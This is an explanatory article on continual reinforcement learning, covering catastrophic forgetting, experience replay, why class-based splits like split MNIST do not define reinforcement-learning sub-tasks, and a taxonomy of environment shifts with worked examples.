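# Environment Shifts as Sub-Tasks in Continual Reinforcement Learning

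## Reinforcement learning, forgetting and the idea of a sub-task

Continual learning is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that must learn one thing after another and keep what they learned before. Most research on it uses supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, a program has no labels. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In continual reinforcement learning, the program must learn by trial and error while the rules of its world change, and keep what it learned before.

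Researchers usually divide the stream of experience in such a world into stretches called sub-tasks. It is not obvious where to divide it, and understanding why requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

### The agent and its environment

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it that responds to its actions is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from the information it has.

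A small robot makes this concrete. Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot, about 9.5 centimetres across, to follow a dark line on the ground. Its camera points downward and delivers a strip of image 5 pixels high and 100 pixels wide, five times a second. The robot has nine actions, each a pair of speeds for its two wheels: three turn it left, three turn it right, and three keep it straight (one of these at zero speed, so that it stands still). The reward depends on d, the horizontal position of the line's left edge in the image:

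r = 0.5 − |d − 50| / 50

The reward is 0.5 for an edge in the exact middle of the image and −0.5 for an edge at the border. Standing still gives a reward of −1. Losing sight of the line also gives −1 and ends the episode (one run from a starting position to a reset).

The state is the full situation, including everything that matters for what happens next, while the observation is only what reaches the agent. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people often simplify the problem by assuming that the observation reveals the state completely. A single camera strip does not, because it shows where the line is but not how fast it is drifting across the image. Bagus and Gepperth feed their neural networks several recent images at once, which recovers some of the missing information.

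If the agent does see the whole state, the standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five things:

M = ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) gives the reward. The last entry, γ (gamma), is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest version of the robot, S holds 33 possible positions of the line, A holds the nine actions, p represents the physics of the wheels and the course of the track, r is the formula above, and γ is 0.75. Papers differ a little in what they list. Bagus and Gepperth put the distribution of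 starting states where others put γ, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, include both, along with a maximum episode length.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ at 0.75, a reward ten steps (two seconds) after the next one counts only about 6% as much, so the robot gains little by planning beyond the next bend. A perfect run would earn 0.5 at every step forever, which gives the maximum possible return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 2.

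### Q-values and how an agent learns them

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best available action from then on. An agent with correct Q-values would have an easy life: in every state it would pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning is a way to estimate these values from experience. In its original form it keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, which for the robot comes to 33 × 9 = 297 entries. After every step it changes one entry:

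Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The term in square brackets is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that target.

Suppose the line's edge is at pixel 70, so the robot has strayed to the left. It turns right, and the edge moves to pixel 60. The reward is 0.5 − 10/50 = 0.3. If the table's current entry for turning right in the old state is 0.4 and the best entry in the new state is 0.8, the target is 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, one of the two settings Bagus and Gepperth considered for their tables, the new entry is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. With their other setting, 0.1, it would be 0.45.

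The value of turning right in that state has risen, partly because of the reward and partly because the state it led to already had a high value. Over many visits, high values spread backwards from good states to the actions that lead to them. The entry for an action the agent never tries keeps its initial value, so Q-learning agents occasionally take a random action.

A table does not work for raw images because there are far too many possible ones. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that maps the observation to one Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move the chosen action's output towards the same target. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and used it to learn 1980s arcade games directly from pixels.

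An actor-critic uses two networks. The policy network (the actor) picks the action, and the value network (the critic) estimates the return that will follow. Training pushes the actor towards actions with a high estimated return and uses the rewards received to correct the critic's estimates.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When Q-learning updates a table, it changes one entry and leaves the other 296 alone, whereas each update to the small network that Bagus and Gepperth used affects all 48,613 weights. Sharing weights is useful because what the network learns about one image carries over to similar images, but a correction for one situation also shifts the outputs for others. Later updates correct the resulting errors only while those other situations keep appearing in training.

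The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities while a network trains on something new. *ARROW* (2026), a paper on continual reinforcement learning, traces the phenomenon to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

Forgetting remains a problem for current agents. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees, and parallel. They compared three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from data its current policy just produced, then discards it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old data and keeps learning from it. Drama builds a model of the environment and trains a policy inside it.

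After the switch from perpendicular to 25-degree spaces, PPO and Drama rapidly lost the ability to park in perpendicular ones, although the two manoeuvres look much alike. To test whether the networks were too small to hold four skills, Nolle and colleagues drew one of the four parking problems at random for each episode, keeping the total amount of training the same. All three algorithms then did about as well as agents trained on a single problem. The networks were therefore large enough for all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order in which the data arrived.

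### Experience replay

SAC retained the perpendicular parking skill for much longer, probably because it uses experience replay. An agent with replay stores each step it takes (state, action, reward, next state) in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

The deep Q-network used replay from the start, to deal with correlated training data rather than changing environments. Successive steps of one run are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit the most recent ones. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that sampling past steps at random breaks up this correlation. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching replay off severely degraded the Atari agent's play.

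In the parking experiment, replay postponed forgetting but did not prevent it. The buffer held only the most recent one million steps, and SAC's performance on perpendicular parking began to decline at around step 1.25 million. By then, half of the perpendicular data had been replaced, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer.

Bagus and Gepperth point out that replay slows the reaction to a change, because new experience is at first a small part of the buffer. In the parking runs, 50,000 steps after the first switch, the buffer would have held 550,000 steps, only about 9% of them from the new kind of space. Replay also suits only some algorithms. PPO's updates are designed for data from the current policy, but a replay buffer also holds data from earlier policies.

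### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep what one has learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which too much plasticity leads to forgetting and too much stability blocks new learning.

Nolle and colleagues encountered both sides of this dilemma when they trained PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that had mattered earlier. They measured forgetting as the average change in performance on the earlier parking problems between the moment the agent finished learning each one and the end of the sequence. Plain PPO scored −0.90, close to total loss, and the best penalty setting improved this only to −0.76. Making the penalty ten times stronger did not reduce forgetting, and it halved the benefit of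 earlier learning for later problems, from 0.062 to 0.031. Both benefits are small, so the drop deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the dilemma.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, observe that an agent can look stable if it stops learning, replays everything it has seen, or keeps a separate model for every problem. An agent that stops learning has no plasticity, and the other two approaches need ever more storage or computation. They also distinguish forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which long training on changing data gradually leaves a network less able to learn anything new.

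### What a sub-task is

A sub-task is a stretch of learning during which the problem's rules, given by the tuple M above, stay fixed. Khetarpal and colleagues use this definition but say "task", as most papers do. A sub-task normally contains many episodes. In the parking experiment, each sub-task lasted 500,000 steps, and the car started over many times within it.

An agent's data can change even when the rules of its environment stay fixed. As the robot's driving improves, its camera records more images of a centred line and fewer of a line about to leave view, even on the same track. The agent therefore causes part of the change in its own experience. The rest comes from an environment shift, a change in the rules themselves, such as a new track or a new reward.

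A task boundary is the moment when one sub-task ends and the next begins. A task identity is a signal of which sub-task the agent is in. An agent may get one without the other. For example, an announcement that the track has changed marks a boundary but doesn't supply an identity, as a label reading "track 2" would. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent can use an identity to choose its behaviour and a boundary as a cue to consolidate what it knows.

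Sub-task identities matter most for networks with several output heads. The output head is a network's last layer, which produces the Q-values or the action. A multi-head network has one head for each sub-task and shares the layers beneath. In the line-following network, the last layer has only 909 of the 48,613 weights, so an extra head for each track would add few weights. But the agent would have to know which track it was on to use the right head.

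Continual learning methods fall into three broad families. Regularisation methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier sub-tasks. Parameter-isolation methods reserve parts of the network for particular sub-tasks, or add new parts as sub-tasks arrive. Replay methods keep some old data, or train a generator to imitate it, and mix the stored or generated data into later training.

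Many of these methods require known boundaries between sub-tasks. When a sub-task ends, standard elastic weight consolidation saves the weights and an estimate of each one's importance. Parameter isolation has to match parts of the network to sub-tasks, and some replay methods divide their memory into a portion for each sub-task. Bagus and Gepperth concluded in 2022 that nearly all existing methods relied on known boundaries and could not detect them.

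With labelled data, a researcher can create sub-tasks by sorting the examples by class and showing the system some classes first and others later. A robot's camera images have no class labels, and the rewards that come with them depend on what the robot did, so its sub-tasks have to be defined another way.

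## Why class labels cannot divide a reinforcement-learning problem

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. Split MNIST divides it by label into five sub-tasks. A network trains on the pictures of 0 and 1, then on those of 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, with only one pair of digits available at a time. The researcher then tests it on all ten digits.

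Making such a sequence takes almost no work. *Continuum* (Douillard and Lesort, 2021) presents a software library that needs only the name of a labelled dataset and the number of new classes per sub-task. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) write in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* that researchers favour this setup because it is simple, transparent and easy to reproduce, but complain that many test their methods nowhere else.

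### Three versions of split MNIST

After grouping the digits into pairs, the researcher still has to decide what information to give the network at test time and what output to require from it. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) uses these two decisions to distinguish three versions of the problem.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task identity along with the picture, so it only has to choose between the two digits of a known pair, such as 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it receives no identity, and for every pair it has to decide whether the picture shows the first or the second digit. With the pairs in numerical order, this means deciding whether the digit is even or odd, which does not require identifying the pair. In class-incremental learning, the network receives no identity and has to choose among all ten digits.

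Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (*Three types of incremental learning*, 2022) ran each of the three versions 20 times with similar networks, shuffling which digits formed the pairs. The table gives the average accuracy at the end of the sequence for ordinary training, elastic weight consolidation, and replay with 100 stored pictures per digit.

| Version | Task identity at test time | Question | Ordinary training | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay |
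|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | given | Which digit of this pair? | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| Domain-incremental | withheld | First or second digit of its pair? | 60% | 63% | 94% |
| Class-incremental | withheld | Which of the ten digits? | 20% | 21% | 89% |

Networks that trained on all the digits at once reached at least 98% in every version. A network that gets the latest pair right and the other four wrong scores 20%, the figure in the bottom row. The 60% in the row above is not much better than tossing a coin.

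Elastic weight consolidation does almost perfectly in one version of split MNIST and fails in another. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that it fails because the network never trains on digits from different pairs together. The network can learn to tell 2 from 3 without losing its ability to tell 0 from 1, yet still be unable to tell 1 from 2. All three versions use the same pictures, so a good score on split MNIST means little unless we know which version was used.

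### What the cut supplies for free

Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, call sequences of this kind the default scenario of continual learning. Cutting by class gives the researcher four useful properties at no cost:

- **Disjoint data.** No picture and no class occurs in two sub-tasks.
- **Fixed statistics.** Within a sub-task, the network can draw pictures at random from the same pile (about 12,000 pictures of 0s and 1s, for example) for as long as training lasts.
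- **Permanent answers.** A picture's label never changes.
- **Known boundaries.** The researcher put them there.

Researchers can unintentionally design methods that depend on these properties. For example, while a network trains on 2s and 3s, a method could penalise a wrong answer of "1" more heavily than confusing a 2 with a 3, because the split guarantees that no 1s will appear. This would be counterproductive if sub-tasks overlapped.

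In their study of the line-following robot, Bagus and Gepperth examined the usual assumptions of continual learning and found problems with each in reinforcement learning. Class labels are missing, and what an agent has in place of labels and datasets also behaves differently.

### The learning target moves

The label for a picture of a 3 is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place for "3" and 0 everywhere else. It is fixed before training starts. The closest thing a Q-learning agent has to a label is the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which changes during training because it includes the agent's own estimate of future reward.

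Suppose an agent walks down a short corridor. A step from state A to state B earns a reward of 0, and a step from B to the exit earns 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 1, so each update sets an estimate equal to its target.

On the first walk, the target for the step from A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the agent's estimate for B is still 0. The target for the step from B is 1, so the estimate for B rises from 0 to 1. On the second walk, the target for the same step from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The target has changed even though the corridor, the action and the reward have not, whereas a picture of a 3 keeps its label however much the network learns about other digits. For a state one step before A, the target would rise from 0 to 0.81 only on the third walk.

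Errors spread the same way. If a neural network overestimated the value of B as 1.5, the target for the step from A would become 1.35, which is 50% too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls this a moving-target problem and warns that a wrong estimate of the future can spread backwards.

A fixed environment has fixed correct Q-values, 0.9 and 1 in the corridor, but the agent does not know them, so it trains on its current estimates. It could instead wait until the end of each walk and train on the rewards it received. In the corridor, this would give the right target for A on the first walk. In general, though, the targets could still change. If the agent took a wrong turn at B on early walks and the correct one later, the return it measured from A would change.

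Deep Q-networks slow the movement of their targets by computing them from an older copy of the network. In one Atari agent studied by Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, the copy was refreshed every 120,000 frames of play, or about 7,500 updates. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) note in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that training between two refreshes amounts to supervised learning, because the target for each stored step stays fixed. Without refreshes, the network would only learn to reproduce the copy's original guesses. The period between refreshes is a little like a sub-task because it has fixed targets and known boundaries, but it ends on a schedule, regardless of what is happening in the game.

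### The policy determines the data

If a classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8, its next picture is still drawn at random. But if the line-following robot turns left when it should turn right, its next image shows the line closer to the edge, or no line at all. The robot's mistakes and improvements both change its training data, and *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) notes that the data keep shifting as long as the policy does.

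Exploration adds to the shift because a Q-learning agent usually starts with many random actions and takes fewer as training goes on (in the robot experiment, their share eventually falls to 0.5%). The mix of situations it encounters would therefore change even if its estimates stayed the same.

Schaul and colleagues measured how fast a policy can change by counting how often a single network update changed which action had the highest Q-value in a given state. For two agents that learn Atari games, this happened in about 9% and 6% of states. They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it would take to change the choice in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably perfect, each update changed about 5% of the choices.

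Many of the switches are probably between actions of nearly equal value, which would make the behaviour steadier than the switching rate implies. The switching continued at a similar rate when Schaul and colleagues froze the data, and again when they also replaced the moving targets with measured returns, so neither moving data nor moving targets are the main cause. The rate dropped sharply only when they trained just a linear function instead of a deep network. Still, the measurement shows that the policy generating an agent's data is unstable even in a game whose rules never change.

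Douillard and Lesort point out that a reinforcement-learning algorithm cannot easily tell a change caused by its own policy from a change of environment, since both produce unfamiliar data. This makes sub-task boundaries hard to detect. In split MNIST, by contrast, the first picture of a 2 always marks the start of a new sub-task.

Boundaries can also be missing altogether. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that pushes a closed box at a single point. To keep the box from rotating, the arm must push in line with the box's centre of mass, which depends on what is inside. The centre of mass varies continuously, so the boxes do not fall into classes, and the robot has to infer where to push from how the box reacts.

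Sub-tasks in reinforcement learning are not disjoint either. Bagus and Gepperth argue that however a sub-task is defined, it will share situations with others. For example, a straight stretch of line occurs on almost any track. Sometimes the shared situations even call for different behaviour, as a later section discusses.

### Three candidates for a class

One could still hope to find something inside a fixed environment that does the work of a class.

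Bagus and Gepperth consider the episode the only candidate for a sub-task in an environment that does not change. Episodes have sharp boundaries, which the agent can detect by itself because the environment resets. But the statistics within an episode are not fixed, because the robot may pass from a straight stretch to a curve and back in one run.

An episode's length also depends on the agent's skill. A beginner loses the line and ends the episode within a few seconds, while a perfect driver would never end its first episode. A new episode does not give the agent anything new to learn either.

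Storage is also a problem, because many continual learning methods save data for every sub-task and assume there will be few sub-tasks. For the robot's network, elastic weight consolidation saves about 97,000 weights and importance values per sub-task. If each episode were a sub-task, the method would have stored 97 million numbers after 1,000 episodes to protect fewer than 50,000 weights.

There is better evidence for dividing the problem by **region of states**. Fedus and colleagues split Atari games into segments by score, so that all moments with the same score belonged to one segment. They then trained the network on one segment at a time and measured its prediction errors on the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments raised the errors on all the rest, while in Pong, training on one segment generally lowered the errors on the others.

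Fedus and colleagues also tested whether this interference limits agents' performance. They copied an agent that had stopped improving at about 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge, started every episode of the copy from the point where the original got stuck, and trained the copy only on what came after. The copy reached as many as 14,500 points, while longer training or a larger network did not get the original past its plateau. Across the whole set of Atari games, adding a second agent in this way improved the median score by 25%, compared with 7.4% for doubling both the size of the network and the length of training. These results suggest that something very like forgetting between sub-tasks can happen within a single unchanged game.

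Still, a region of states is a poor substitute for a class. Fedus and colleagues call the score an imperfect marker, and the Pong result suggests why. Rallies are much alike, so dividing them by score separates moments that need the same skill. The robot's track seems to divide more naturally into straight stretches, left curves and right curves, but a single unlabelled image of an off-centre line could result from either a bend or bad steering.

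Regions also depend on one another, unlike sets of images. At the edge of a region, the learning target comes from the estimate for the next region, just as the target for A in the corridor came from B. An agent also cannot finish with one region before it starts the next. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it must play through the first room every time to reach the second. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that an agent may have to learn several sub-policies in turn within one problem. This gives the regions a rough order of discovery, but the agent keeps returning to the early ones.

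The division can still be useful as a training technique. *Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a remedy for interference that relies on dividing experience into contexts. But contexts found this way are part of the solution, and a researcher cannot give them to the agent beforehand as the definition of the problem.

Actions resemble class labels in that a Q-network has one output for each action, as a classifier has one for each class. But a recorded action only shows what the agent did, which may have been a mistake or a random move, whereas a label gives the right answer for a picture.

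Suppose one trained the robot on left turns first, the way split MNIST starts with the digits 0 and 1. The target for a left turn includes the best value among all nine actions in the next state, and the outputs for six of those would still be untrained. The robot would also struggle to collect data. Before training, the robot in Bagus and Gepperth's study only turned left, and it lost the line immediately.

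If states were instead sorted by the action that currently looks best, 6% to 9% of them would change class after a single update, according to Schaul and colleagues' figures. Even stable classes would not isolate a skill, because the trained robot used seven of its nine actions just to follow a straight line.

### Classes are only one way to divide labelled data

Supervised learning does not have to divide its data by class either, which is a fair objection to the whole comparison. In permuted MNIST, one of its best-known benchmarks, every sub-task contains all ten digits and applies its own random reordering to the pixels. Van de Ven and Tolias used ten such sub-tasks and padded the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, so each reordering shuffled 1,024 positions. The reordered pictures look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network can learn one ordering as well as another because its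 structure does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

The question ("which digit?") stays the same, and only the appearance of the pictures changes. Other sequences change the pictures less drastically, by rotating the digits a further 45 degrees for each sub-task, or by showing cows on grass and later cows on a beach. Reinforcement-learning researchers do something similar when they alter an environment. Van de Ven and Tolias illustrate domain-incremental learning with an agent that must survive in different environments without having to identify them.

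So the absence of classes does not set reinforcement learning apart, and a researcher who divides a problem by changing its conditions is following a supervised precedent. But permuted MNIST lacks only one of the four properties, since its sub-tasks share the same ten classes. A 3 with scrambled pixels is still labelled 3, the network's guesses do not affect which picture comes next, and the researcher knows exactly when the pixel order changes. In reinforcement learning, the target moves and the data depend on the policy however the problem is divided.

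Permuted MNIST is also a weak guide to which methods will carry over. Van de Ven and colleagues report that researchers now rarely use it because they find it too artificial. In their review, Bagus and colleagues add that a network can reach good accuracy on it without any special method for continual learning.

Despite these differences, reinforcement learning can still borrow from supervised continual learning. Bagus and Gepperth adapted several of its replay methods to the robot after simplifying the problem by announcing the boundaries and using tracks that did not conflict. Not every shift in an agent's data counts as a new sub-task. The review by Bagus and colleagues uses the term "continual reinforcement learning" only for settings that change more than those in ordinary reinforcement learning.

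Without class labels, a reinforcement-learning problem has to be divided by the rules of its environment. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a supervised sub-task as a dataset of inputs and labels, and a reinforcement-learning sub-task as a Markov decision process. Creating a new sub-task therefore requires changing at least one of the process's five parts.

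## What can change in an environment

To describe a sequence of sub-tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues give each one its own fixed decision process. For sub-task number k, it is

M_k = ⟨S_k, A_k, p_k, r_k, γ_k⟩

together with a distribution of starting states. If the sub-task begins at step t_k, every step obeys M_k until the next task boundary at t_(k+1). The definition sets no minimum length. Khetarpal and colleagues allow, as an extreme case, an endless supply of sub-tasks that last one step each, which would leave an agent no time to learn any of them.

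The five entries of the MDP tuple do not exactly match the things that can change in an environment. The tuple leaves out how the agent observes the state, for example through a camera. It also includes the discount factor γ, but changing γ is not an environment shift, because it changes the agent's goal and not the rules that generate its observations and rewards.

### One step in five components

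Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and executes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and returns reward r. The probability of the whole combination is a product of five factors:

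p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors follow the order of events. The last two omit the observation o because, given the state and action, what the camera recorded doesn't affect where the robot ends up or its reward. p(s) is a separate component only at the start of an episode, when it is the distribution of starting states, p(s₀). At every later step, the state comes from the previous step.

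A shift is a change in this joint probability at some moment, which requires at least one of the five mechanisms to change. The table gives the condition for each, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example.

| Component | Condition for a shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p_before(s₀) ≠ p_after(s₀) | The owner moves the charging dock, so runs start in the hallway instead of the kitchen. |
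| Observation | p_before(o ∣ s) ≠ p_after(o ∣ s) | Dust settles on the lens, and the same room gives a blurrier image. |
| Executed action | π_before(a ∣ s, o) ≠ π_after(a ∣ s, o), with the same weights | An update rounds the network's numbers to save memory, which tips some close decisions the other way. |
| Transition | p_before(s′ ∣ s, a) ≠ p_after(s′ ∣ s, a) | On a new thick carpet, the same wheel command moves the robot less far. |
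| Reward | p_before(r ∣ s, a, s′) ≠ p_after(r ∣ s, a, s′) | The owner starts to deduct points for bumping into furniture. |

A change in the executed action differs from the other changes because it happens inside the robot. Wibowo and colleagues include it because rounding or different hardware can alter the agent's choices without any learning. But they classify motor noise that occurs after the network's choice as a transition shift, since *a* stands for the action before the noise.

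Changes that look alike to a person can also belong to different components. Wibowo and colleagues treat a scene's appearance as part of the state, so a repainted wall is an initial-state shift, a lamp that moves during the run is a transition shift, and a tilted camera is an observation shift.

This classification matters in practice because a method can cope much better with one kind of visual change than another, so calling it "robust to visual change" can be misleading. Wibowo and colleagues estimated what share of its success rate each of several methods lost on a robot-hand benchmark when the visual conditions changed after training. Under strong colour changes, PIE-G lost about 30% and SGQN about 64%. Under strong changes in camera view, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%.

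### Why learning is not a shift

An agent's data also change as its policy improves, but Wibowo and colleagues do not call this a shift, because they compare the situations before and after with the network weights held fixed. Suppose someone restores a robot vacuum's old weights after months of learning. If the old mix of images returns, only the policy had changed, but if the robot gets stuck on a carpet it used to cross, the environment has changed too.

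An environment shifts when the mechanism that generates the data changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations keep changing, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start to move at random, or two cells at a time, the transition rule has changed and there is a shift.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that learns from another policy's recorded data and then starts to act on its own. It may meet situations that are rare in that data, but the environment's rules can be the same.

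If an agent's learning counted as a shift in its environment, the idea of a sub-task would be useless. Schaul and colleagues' Atari agents changed some of their preferred actions at nearly every update, so nearly every update would start a new sub-task.

A drawback of the definition is that it depends on information the agent does not have. A researcher who edits a simulator knows which mechanism changed, but outside the laboratory only the data and the agent's performance can be observed. Wibowo and colleagues regard identifying the source of a change from this evidence as an open problem.

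A change also has to affect situations that occur. A new carpet in a room the robot never enters leaves the joint probability unchanged.

### A shift that the observations conceal

Wibowo and colleagues use a robot with two positions, left and right, to show how a shift can escape notice. Before the shift, 70% of runs begin on the left, and the camera is accurate. After the shift, 30% begin on the left, and the camera mirrors its image, so a robot on the right sees "left" and vice versa. The robot therefore sees "left" at the start of 70% of runs both before and after the shift.

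| True position | Camera shows | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | "right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | "left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | "right" | 0.3 | 0 |

The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 before the shift and 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 after it, so someone with only the starting images could not detect the shift, even though every row of the table has changed. The initial state and the observation both shifted, and their effects on the images cancelled out. These effects cannot cancel in the joint probability of state and observation, because changing the camera does not change how often the robot starts on the left.

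Such a shift can severely disrupt behaviour. Suppose the robot's charger is on the left, and the robot has learned to stay put when it sees "left" and to drive left when it sees "right". Before the shift, it always reached the charger, but afterwards it would sit still on the wrong side in 70% of runs. Its movements could reveal the change, because when it drives left, the mirrored image shows it moving right.

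### What changes, and what drives the change

Khetarpal and colleagues classify changing environments by two properties. The scope is the set of things that change, which can be any selection from

{S, A, r, p, x, O}

where x is the function that produces observations and O is the set of possible observations. Transitions, rewards and the observation mechanism appear both here and in Wibowo and colleagues' list. The scope also covers the sets themselves, as when a robot vacuum gains a mop and with it some new actions. On the other hand, it has no entry for the executed action. According to Pan and colleagues, benchmarks often change only the rewards and transitions, sometimes the observations too, and keep the states and actions fixed.

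The driver is what causes an environment to change. If the rules never change, the driver is "stationary". Change is passive if it is independent of the agent's actions, active if it depends on them, and hybrid if both kinds occur.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates active change with a robot that either walks or runs each day. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running is faster and earns 10, but it wears out the motors and slightly reduces the rewards for both on later days.

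Suppose the wear from each day of running cuts all later rewards by 5%. A robot that always runs earns 10, then 9.5, then about 9.0. From the sixth day on, it earns less than the 8 a day that a robot earns by always walking. After ten days, the runner has earned just over 80 in total and the walker 80. From then on the walker is ahead, and the runner's total stays below 200 however long it works.

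The wear reduces the rewards for running and walking equally, so running still earns 25% more on any single day. A method that assumes passive change would wrongly attribute the falling rewards to outside causes, keep choosing to run, and make the damage worse. Real motors also corrode with age, which makes the change hybrid.

Other learners can also change an environment. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that an agent can treat other agents as part of an unchanging environment if their policies are fixed. A warehouse robot could treat the robots around it this way, but once those robots start to learn, the same action in the same place may have different results from one week to the next.

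### Jumps, drifts and budgets

Some assumption about how the rules change is necessary, because experience from an environment that changes arbitrarily says nothing reliable about its future. Let f(i, t) stand for any of the rules, such as the reward for a state and action i at time t. Khetarpal and colleagues give two common assumptions. **Piecewise** change means that the rule is constant between certain moments:

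f(i, t) = f₀(i) for 0 ≤ t < t₀, f₁(i) for t₀ ≤ t < t₁, and so on

**Lipschitz** change means that the rule can change no faster than a fixed rate C:

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C · |t − t′|

A **variation budget** limits the total amount of change instead. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

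B_r = Σ max |r_(t+1)(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

B_p = Σ max ‖p_(t+1)(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁

Both sums run over all steps, and each maximum is the largest change in the rule for any state and action at that step. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all possible next states.

Suppose the reward for cleaning the hallway rises from 0.2 to 0.8, either all at once or by 0.006 at each of 100 steps. Both changes require a reward budget of 0.6, but a rate limit of C = 0.006 per step allows only the gradual one. If the reward later fell back to 0.2, the budget would have to be 1.2, because it counts the total change in both directions.

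Only piecewise change produces sub-tasks with boundaries. The jump has one sub-task before it and one after. The creep could be divided into about a hundred one-step sub-tasks, but the division would not be meaningful. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents coverage of both slow and abrupt change as the main advantage of a variation budget. Because it covers both, a budget can't be used to determine where a sub-task ends, or whether there are any.

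It is often more realistic to assume that an environment changes at a bounded rate. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a glider in a changing atmosphere and vehicles in shifting traffic. Instead of sub-tasks, they use snapshots, each of which is the fixed process that would result from freezing the rules at one instant. Their agent knows the current snapshot but not future ones. Because the rate of change is bounded, the agent can calculate how far the rules could move by any later step, and it plans for the worst case within that range.

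Lecarpentier and Rachelson measure changes in transitions differently from Cheung and colleagues, using a distance that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a command that used to take a robot to cell 3 of a corridor now takes it to cell 4. Cheung and colleagues sum the absolute differences in probability, which gives 2, and would give 2 even if the robot ended up in cell 300. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's distance is 1 for the move to cell 4 and 297 for the move to cell 300.

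A learner can get a guarantee without any boundaries. When the world changes, Murphy notes, there may be no single best policy to compare an agent with, so theorists compare it with the best policy for each moment. Cheung and colleagues proved that the total shortfall of their algorithm, which estimates the rules from recent data only, grows at most roughly in proportion to

(B_r + B_p)^(1/4) · T^(3/4)

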